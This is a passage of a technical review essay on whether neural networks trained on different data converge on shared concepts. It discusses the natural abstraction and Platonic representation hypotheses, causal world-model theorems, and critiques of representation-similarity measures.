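These experiments show that directions shift, but they don't explain how much shift to expect. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive an answer for a very simple network. Every example has a shape (square or circle) and a colour (red or blue). They compare the step from circle to square among red examples with the same step among blue ones, and measure how consistent the shape direction is by α, the cosine of the angle between the two steps.

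Let a be the part of a vector that depends on shape alone, and b the part that depends on the combination of shape and colour. The red step is then 2(a + b) and the blue step is 2(a − b). If a and b are at right angles,

α = (|a|² − |b|²) / (|a|² + |b|²) = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = |b|² / |a|².

The inputs and the targets that the network learns to produce each have a value of ν. Yang and colleagues prove that in a linear network with one hidden layer, long training brings the hidden layer's ν to √(ν_inputs × ν_targets).

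If the inputs have ν = 0.5 and the targets have ν = 0.08, the hidden layer ends at 0.2 and α is 0.67. If the targets have ν = 0.5 instead, α falls to 0.33. They also give a formula for the effect on probes. If squares and circles are four standard deviations apart, a shape probe fitted on red examples makes 9% errors on blue ones when α is 0.67 and 25% when α is 0.33, compared with 2% when the steps are parallel. The lottery advertisements add an interaction of this sort, because they favour a word for being both a superlative and about luck.

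In this theory, a direction's consistency is a property of the data, and no training method keeps it fixed when the data changes. But training may have to run for a very long time before α settles. With small starting weights, α can rise almost to 1 and stay there for most of any realistic training run, so a direction can look more consistent than the data alone would make it.

Language models are very different from this setting. Their targets are single words drawn from a distribution, so Yang and colleagues expect the targets' ν to matter, but they find that networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity depend less on the targets and more on the inputs. They tested a side prediction, that nonlinear steps weaken alignment, on the language model Gemma 4 E2B. Removing one such step made the directions for all 18 translation concepts more consistent and improved the accuracy of probes on new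 words by about one percentage point.

### Sharks, dolphins and image classifiers

If similar data produces similar directions, that suggests a more modest hypothesis than Wentworth's. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher at Charles University in Prague, proposed one in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post from May 2026. He expects learners to arrive at the same concepts when they face similar data and similar pressures, and expects the agreement to be fragile when those change. He expects this to work like convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins had very different ancestors but have similar bodies, because both needed to swim fast in water. The resemblance also depended on both having a spine. Squid, which have no spine, hunt in the same water and look very different.

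Wentworth, in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, claims that learners converge on similar concepts and that most human concepts summarise the information about a part of the world that is relevant far away from it. Kulveit accepts much of the convergence but denies that it shows where the concepts come from. Similar learners could agree because of the world they learn about or because they are alike. In Kulveit's view, aliens from our universe would probably have concepts of arithmetic and solid objects, and would acquire concepts of apples, chairs and promises if they studied human data.

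The post's main example is image classifiers, which agree with people about ordinary photographs. If someone searches for tiny changes to a picture of an apple that raise the score for "toaster", the classifier soon confidently labels it a toaster, while people still see an apple with faint noise. This search changes the data, because it produces images that almost never occur in photographs. Fort and others trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required consistent answers. Fooling these classifiers took changes that make sense to people. For instance, to turn an elephant into a dinosaur, the search coloured it green and added spikes. Kulveit concludes that learners trained on internet images converge on human-like visual concepts, but only if their architecture has some constraint of this kind.

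One could take the same result as support for natural abstractions. An elephant is still an elephant when seen from further away, so consistency across resolutions reflects a fact about elephants that the ordinary classifiers did not use. Adding this consistency brought the classifiers closer to the human concept without any information about how people perceive elephants.

Commenters disputed whether the two hypotheses differ. One argued that the important pressures, to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, are close to universal. If so, the concepts they produce would be natural in every sense that matters. The commenter added that if convergence required learners to share more than these pressures, the hypothesis would lose the strength that made it interesting. Another pointed out that the convergent evolution of wings and the physics of flight are aspects of the same phenomenon.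 These arguments work well for concepts such as solid objects or arithmetic. They give less support to evidence from language models, because the models also share a pressure to predict what people write, which an alien or a weather-forecasting network would not.

One commenter also noted that colours close together in one coordinate system can be far apart in another, so a concept that consists of a cluster seems to depend on the choice of coordinates. Another replied that work on natural abstractions uses information theory, which gives the same result in any coordinates. That is right, but measures of information still depend on the probability distribution, and therefore on the choice of data. A variable can satisfy mediation and redundancy under one distribution and fail them under another.

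### Agents that must cope with every change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes in the data must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Such a model specifies what would happen if someone intervened, as well as which things occur together.

To illustrate the argument, suppose it rains on 30% of days. The road is wet on 90% of rainy days and 20% of days without rain, so it is wet on 41% of all days. We can't tell from these figures alone whether rain wets roads or wet roads bring rain. An agent bets on whether the road is wet, and we tell it about any intervention before it bets. Someone then tosses a biased coin and makes it rain with probability q, and otherwise dries the road.

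1. If rain wets roads, the road is wet with probability 0.9q. A good agent switches its bet from "dry" to "wet" when q passes 0.56.
2. From the switching point alone, we can calculate that rain wets the road about 0.5 / 0.56, or 90%, of the time.
3. If wet roads brought rain, making it rain would do nothing to the road. It would be wet with probability 0.41q, and a good agent would never switch.

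We can therefore infer both the direction and the strength of the cause from the agent's bets. Richens and Everitt use switching points like this to reconstruct the whole causal network behind the agent's payoff, in all but a few finely balanced environments. If the agent's performance is slightly below optimal, the errors in the reconstruction grow in proportion to the shortfall.

This result doesn't depend on the agent's architecture or on a single data distribution, which is what the natural abstraction hypothesis needs. But it rests on the strong assumption that the agent does well under interventions on every variable in the environment, including random mixtures of those interventions. The original proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the outcome it is betting on. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result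 to decisions that do affect the outcome. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proved a related theorem for agents that can pursue many goals, and Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent performs well on average. Suppose two histories call for opposite bets, each with a 75% chance of success, and an agent's memory doesn't distinguish them. Whatever it does, it wins half the time on average instead of three quarters, a loss of one third. An agent with a smaller loss must remember the difference. Nayebi uses this to show that two agents' memories match up to a relabelling if both agents do almost perfectly on the same family of tests, those tests cover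 every difference that matters, and neither agent remembers anything unnecessary.

The one-distribution objection applies in a new form to "the same family of tests", since agents with different tests could remember different things. The relabelling also need not be linear, as with natural latents. A deeper difficulty with using any of these results as evidence for natural abstractions is that Richens and Everitt take the list of environmental variables as given, and define the changes as interventions on those variables. An agent that copes with changes in rainfall must model rainfall, but the hypothesis is supposed to explain why rainfall should be one of the variables, rather than some contrived mixture of rainfall and road traffic.

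### What next-token training supplies

A language model's guesses during training don't alter the text, so they satisfy the original restriction on decisions. The robustness requirement is an obstacle, because training rewards accuracy on the text that developers collected, and no one tests the model under every intervention on the world that the text describes. Richens and Everitt note that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't help if the training data can't identify that model.

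Data from several environments can sometimes show which of two things causes the other. Roads are wet more often in a rainy month, but in a month of extra street cleaning they are wet more often without more rain. Someone who knows what changed in each month can infer that rain causes wet roads and not the reverse. Invariant risk minimization and related methods use such comparisons to find features whose relation to the answer stays the same in every environment. Web text also comes from many environments, but ordinary training mixes them together, usually without a record of how they differed.

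Arpit (2026), in *CausalNTP*, tested next-token training on invented worlds whose causes he knew. Each world had 64 variables, and a variable's causes determined its value, except that the sign sometimes flipped at random. Transformers trained on lists of these values did not learn to predict a variable from its causes alone, whether the lists put causes before effects or shuffled them. With shuffled lists, using the effects too was the right strategy, because a flipped sign passes on to the variable's effects and a model can detect the flip from them. The models came much closer to relying on causes alone after Arpit added a second training objective, which penalised them for changing a prediction when he moved the effects ahead of the variable being predicted.

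The test is stricter than the natural abstraction hypothesis requires, since a good predictor should infer rain from wet roads. But it shows that accurate next-token prediction can conflict with robustness to interventions.

Text may make up for some of this, because people write about causes. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that the regularities in scientific writing track real causal structure because the writers understand that structure, and cites tests in which GPT-4 did far better than chance at identifying which of two variables causes the other. A model could learn from text that rain wets roads without ever seeing an intervention, and that knowledge would remain true under many changes of data. But people would already have chosen and named the variables.

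## Comparisons of models trained on different kinds of data

If a network trained only on photographs arranges pictures of wet roads in much the same way that a language model arranges descriptions of them, people's choice of words can hardly be the whole explanation for the similarity. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as networks grow and improve, those trained on different kinds of data converge on one statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name compares photographs and sentences to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all that the prisoners there can see of the things outside.

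### Photographs and sentences about the same events

The argument for convergence assumes an idealised world made up of a series of events, each of which leaves exactly one photograph and one sentence. Either is enough to identify the event. A network is trained to tell whether two photographs come from nearby moments or random ones. For a common family of such networks, the best solution makes the dot product of the two photographs' vectors equal, up to a constant, to the logarithm of how many times more often than chance they occur together. Word-embedding methods use the same log-ratio. If storms and flooded roads occur together three times as often as chance would predict, the log-ratio is log 3, about 1.1, for the events, the photographs of them and the sentences about them. A network trained on the photographs and one trained on the sentences would therefore have the same dot products,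 apart from the constant. Vectors with the same dot products have the same lengths and angles, so a rotation and a shift would map each direction in one network to its counterpart in the other.

Real data doesn't meet these conditions. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and Huh and colleagues point out that a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two networks' representations can match only as far as their data carries the same information. Consistent with this, language models' caption vectors matched the image vectors better when the captions were longer.

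They also tried the idea on colours. They counted how often two colours appeared within four pixels of each other in a collection of small photographs, and used the counts to draw a map of the colours. Language models' vectors for 20 colour words gave roughly the same map, and both maps resembled a standard chart of how people perceive colour. The test was small and the maps were compared by eye, but the pixel counts used no text.

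### Counting shared neighbours

The main experiments test whether two models' vectors have the same nearest neighbors, which is a weaker condition than having equal dot products. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and computed vectors for the images with a vision model and for the captions with a language model. They then listed the ten nearest images to each image and the ten nearest captions to its caption. The score is the average share of items that appear on both lists, counting an image and its caption as the same item.

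If each list has two entries, the nearest images to a photograph of a red car might show a red bus and a blue car, while the nearest captions describe a blue car and a bicycle. Only the blue car is on both lists, so this item scores ½.

In these 2024 results, language models that predicted text better also shared more neighbours with vision models. The highest score was 0.16, meaning that an average of 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score reflects strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with most of the differences unexplained. They also found that, among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more alike.

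The test used open language models of the time, such as BLOOM and Llama 3. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with 55 language models, including much newer ones. Among the strongest, models with better scores on reasoning and general knowledge no longer agreed more with DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without captions. The trend partly continued when the models were ranked by how well they predict text. That ranking is more relevant to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is about good predictors.

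### Correcting for chance

Some measures give unrelated networks a positive score. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) tabulates the similarities between all pairs of items in each network, centres both tables, and computes the cosine between them. It is a global measure, because distant pairs count as well as neighbours. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the CKA of unrelated networks rises with the number of dimensions in their vectors, which is usually higher in larger models. Researchers add a further bias when they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report only the best score, because deeper networks provide more pairs.

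Gröger and colleagues correct for both biases by shuffling the captions many times, so that images are paired with the wrong ones. They find the best-layer score for each shuffle and set a threshold that only 5% of shuffles exceed. They then rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect agreement remains 1. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. As language models became more capable, their representations grew more similar to those of vision models in which items are close together, but not in how close. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

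The correction weakened the original case less than this might suggest, because Huh and colleagues had found only a very weak trend with CKA. That is partly why they counted neighbours instead.

In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues replied that the correction can itself remove a real trend. The CKA produced by chance rises with the number of dimensions a layer's vectors effectively use. On 1,024 items, two unrelated layers that each spread evenly over 100 dimensions score about 0.10 on average, and two that spread over 400 score about 0.39. The layers with the most effective dimensions therefore set the threshold, even if other layers gave the best real score. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, which gives a corrected score of 0.30/0.90 = 0.33. A larger model agrees more with the vision model, with a best score of 0.50,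 but one of its other layers raises the threshold to 0.35, so its corrected score is lower, at 0.15/0.65 = 0.23.

This happened to different degrees in four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between a model's size and its best-layer CKA with vision models.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
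| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems fair, although their explanation is incomplete. They predicted that correcting each pair of layers before choosing the best would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but it didn't. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also contribute only three model sizes each, too few for a reliable trend.

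Another result from Shi and colleagues is more worrying for the hypothesis because it affects the neighbour counts that both sides accept. Huh and colleagues cap unusually large entries in the vectors before comparing them. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step in the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, the correlation between model size and neighbour overlap changed from 0.84 to −0.92. Capping is reasonable, since a few huge entries can otherwise dominate every distance, but a trend that changes sign with the preprocessing is weak support for the claim that all networks are converging.

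### How fine the agreement is

With only 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the collection, and they may not be very near. If the collection contains three cars, a photograph of a car will have other vehicles among its neighbours, and so will its caption. In a collection of millions, the photograph's neighbours in the vision model may be cars photographed from the same angle, while the caption's neighbours in the language model may be descriptions of the same make, so the two lists no longer match even though both are sensible.

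Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as they enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million. An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times what chance would give, but more than 99% of the neighbours differ. The overlap stayed stable when they lengthened the neighbour lists to always cover the nearest 1% of the collection. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so collection size alone can't explain the fall.

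Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to the change of scale, since an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection. This is compatible with Koepke's conclusion that images and text share coarse categories but differ in the details, which Shi and colleagues' own measurements also support. When they enlarged a collection 64-fold, the overlap between vision and language models fell by about 90%, while two copies of a small language model with different random seeds agreed about as much as before.

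You, Jang and colleagues (*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, 2026) argue that the important contrast is between relations and distances, rather than between local and global structure. To compare relations globally, they link all the items for each model in a minimum spanning tree, the network with the smallest total length, and count the links that two models' trees share. This overlap remained after the correction for chance and generally grew with model size. Both this overlap and neighbour overlap weakened when they also required the lengths of the shared links to match.

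Both parts of this result need qualifying. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links make up about 88% of the links that vision and language models share, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats the local one. The test of distances is also so demanding that models with broadly similar geometry could fail it. In the formula that You and colleagues use, a shared link whose length differs by 20% keeps 83% of its weight at the tolerant setting but almost none at the middle setting, where even a 1% difference removes more than 60%.

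### Untrained networks

Shuffling captions shows how similar unrelated vectors look. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) used a different baseline, untrained language models with random weights. Usama and Chang gave 14 models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average CKA was 0.864 between two untrained models and 0.612 between two trained ones. Neighbour overlap was also higher between untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from the transformer design, and that training makes the models less similar.

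An untrained network still passes on information about its input. Two problems with many words in common will probably get similar vectors in any transformer, so two networks can score as similar before either has learned anything. A lower score after training is compatible with the models having learned something in common, because they may have replaced a crude resemblance based on shared words with one based on meaning, which different models represent in slightly different ways. The CKA figures also have no correction for width. Murphy and Brostow compared how language models arrange words and found that trained layers agreed more than random ones, though their random networks kept trained unembeddings.

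The baseline is a serious problem for comparisons between language models, but less so for comparisons between images and captions. An untrained vision network would presumably group photographs by their pixels, and an untrained language model would group captions by their words. There is little reason to expect those groupings to match. A score of 0.16 between images and text may therefore be better evidence of shared knowledge than a score of 0.6 between two language models.

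Usama and Chang also found that the models' vectors were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception. If models became similar by representing reality correctly, we would expect their vectors to be more alike on the problems they got right.

### Do shared neighbours imply shared directions?

Two models' vectors can share concept directions without sharing neighbours, and vice versa. The table gives the positions of four words on a plane in three invented models.

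| Word | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| cats | (0, 1) | (0, 5) | (0, 1) |
| dog | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| dogs | (3, 1) | (3, 5) | (4, 0) |

A and B both have a direction for the plural, and stretching the second axis turns A into B. But their neighbour overlap is zero, because the nearest neighbour of "cat" is "cats" in A and "dog" in B, and the other three words also have different nearest neighbours. A and C have the same nearest neighbours, but no matrix can turn A into C, because in C the step from "cat" to "cats" is at right angles to the step from "dog" to "dogs".

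More items and longer lists of neighbours would make it harder for one property to hold while the other fails completely. But with an overlap of 0.16, most neighbours don't match, so the directions could still vary a great deal.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) argues that shared linear structure produces shared neighbours. In this account, every object has a small set of attributes, and a model represents the object as a weighted sum of one direction per attribute, plus noise. The attributes are the same for all models, but each model has its own directions and weights. If the directions are almost perpendicular and the noise is small, the dot product of two objects' vectors depends mainly on how many attributes they share. For example, if each object has four attributes with a weight of ½ each, two objects that share three attributes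 have a dot product of about 3 × ¼ = 0.75, and two that share one have a dot product of about 0.25. Objects therefore have nearly the same neighbours in any model with the same attributes, whatever directions it uses. Differences in the weights can still distort the larger distances.

To test this, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors of vision and language models. The sparse features often agreed better between images and text than the original vectors did, as the account predicts. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones, as they would if models estimated each word's attributes from a limited number of examples.

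The theorems about identical predictions also allow a different matrix for each model, so it is not a problem that each model has its own directions. But if there are more attributes than dimensions, one matrix may not be able to match up all the directions at once.

On this account, models that share concepts are likely to agree on which items are neighbours, but we can't reliably infer shared concepts from that agreement. For example, one model could represent a red wooden chair, a red plastic toy and an unpainted wooden toy using the attributes "red", "wooden" and "toy". Each object has two of these attributes, and each pair of objects shares one. Another model could give all three objects one common attribute and each object one attribute of its own. Each pair would still share one attribute, so the dot products would be the same, but the second model would have no concept of red, wood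 or toys.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a more general version of this objection, which they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose some internal state responds to dogs, and also to horses in poor light. It could represent dogs, with occasional errors, or it could represent "dog or dimly lit horse". Even if a second network had a state that responded to exactly the same inputs, we could not tell from the match which of the two is represented. Landau and Keren suggest looking at what the rest of the network uses the state for. Changing the data might also help, since a natural concept of a dog should not depend on the lighting.

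More direct evidence about directions comes from a 2022 study by Merullo and others, cited by Huh and colleagues, in which one linear projection from a vision model to a language model was enough for good performance on image captioning and questions about images. The researchers trained the projection for this purpose, so it may have found a few useful directions without matching the rest. To measure how many directions might match, Koepke and colleagues compared how a vision model and a language model rank the distances between ImageNet images, using 500-word captions for the language model. The rank correlation was 0.75 with only the three directions in which each model's vectors varied most, and 0.55 with all directions. The models seem to share a few broad directions that separate the main categories. These results don't show that they share directions as specific as those researchers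 have transferred between language models.

### Molecules and materials

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take the positions of atoms in space as input, and others take strings in a standard notation, such as "CCO" for ethanol. Among the materials models that predict energy, those with smaller errors had representations more similar to the best model's. This trend also held within families of related models.

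As with the theorems about identical predictions, part of this follows from the fact alone that the models all predict energy well, since any model that does so must represent whatever determines energy.

The comparison between strings and atomic positions is more informative. Models given only strings agreed with models given positions more than any vision model had agreed with a language model in the earlier work. Even general language models did about as well as the specialised string models when given the same strings. Edamadaka and colleagues explain that the test molecules were all close to their lowest-energy shapes, so a string contains nearly all the information in the positions. This is close to the one-to-one match between kinds of data that Huh and colleagues assume, and it may be why the agreement is higher than for photographs and captions. Models of protein sequences and models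 of protein structures agreed almost twice as well as the string and position models did.

The models' training data was only partly independent. Most of the models that take atomic positions as input were trained on OMat24, the collection of simulated materials that Edamadaka and colleagues also used to measure the accuracy trend. Training data also influenced the representations more than architecture did. Two versions of the model MACE have very similar designs, but the representations of the version trained on small molecules were far from those of the version trained on materials.

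The models did worst on molecules unlike their training data. Nearly all of them collapsed onto similar representations that kept little information about the molecules. By global measures, their representations were more alike for these molecules than for familiar materials. As with the untrained language models, this similarity partly reflected how little the models had learned about the inputs. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that current models do not yet encode truly universal structure, although they regard the convergence on familiar inputs as evidence of a common representation of physical reality.

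### Models that predict the effects of actions

A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained such models in five simulated environments, with tasks that included steering through a maze, pushing an object and moving a rope. Each model used one of seven existing image networks, whose weights stayed fixed. A second network, the predictor, learned to forecast the image network's next output from earlier frames and actions.

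Li and colleagues used the predictor that planned best overall as a reference and counted how many neighbours the others shared with it. After one round of training, the predictors usually agreed less than the image networks they started from. By the tenth round, the agreement had often risen again, especially when the image networks were transformers. So learning to predict the same events brought the predictors closer together, and their similarity wasn't simply inherited from their image networks. The scores did not keep rising steadily in later rounds.

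The predictor built on ResNet, an older convolutional design, stayed far from the reference in every environment. Its poor performance on several tasks does not seem to fully explain this, because in the maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more than three of the transformer-based models, and was still the least similar to the reference. This fits Kulveit's view that convergence depends on learners being alike, and is some evidence against the claim that competence alone is enough.

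These models provide little evidence about the effect of training on independent data, because all the predictors were trained in the same environments with the same objective and architecture. The experiment shows that a shared task can make networks with different inputs more alike, but two world models trained in different environments would be a better test of natural abstractions.

### Data that people collect

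People chose all of this data. They point cameras at things that interest them, and the cameras record red, green and blue light to suit human eyes. Chemists decide which molecules to simulate, and programmers decide what a simulated maze contains. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in the networks. Researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do, and prefer designs that run well on existing hardware, so networks could converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. By this argument, adding photographs and molecules to text broadens the human viewpoint but is still limited to it. Koepke and colleagues apply the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt* to image and language models. It means the world as a particular creature perceives it, such as through heat for a tick or echoes for a bat. One could say that all our datasets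 come from the *Umwelt* of a single species and its instruments.

The obvious reply is that the properties of molecules don't depend on how people describe them. A water molecule would have the same energy if nobody had named water, and a model that predicts that energy wrongly can't fix the error by using different words. Human selection also doesn't explain why different instruments agree. People designed both the mercury thermometer and the infrared camera, but their readings match because the object they measure has a temperature.

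This reply works well for quantities such as energy, but less well for concepts that describe what has the energy. A model that reads atomic positions receives a list of atoms, already separated and labelled by element. Chemists have therefore already divided matter into parts, which a learner should do for itself according to the natural abstraction hypothesis. The theorems about robust agents have the same gap, since they take the list of variables as given. World models are a better test in this respect because they start from pixels and have to find the objects themselves, although programmers defined the objects in the simulators they learn from.

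Human selection of the data also doesn't make a concept artificial. Selection can hide some of the world's regularities and leave others intact, and any learner may be able to find those that remain. But it limits the range of learners we have sampled, since none of them chose their own data or built their own instruments. To conclude that an alien with other senses would find the same concept, we need a reason why the concept doesn't depend on who is measuring. We have one for the temperature of a gas, because collisions soon make almost every other detail useless for prediction. Nobody has given a comparable argument for most of the concepts that vision and language models share.
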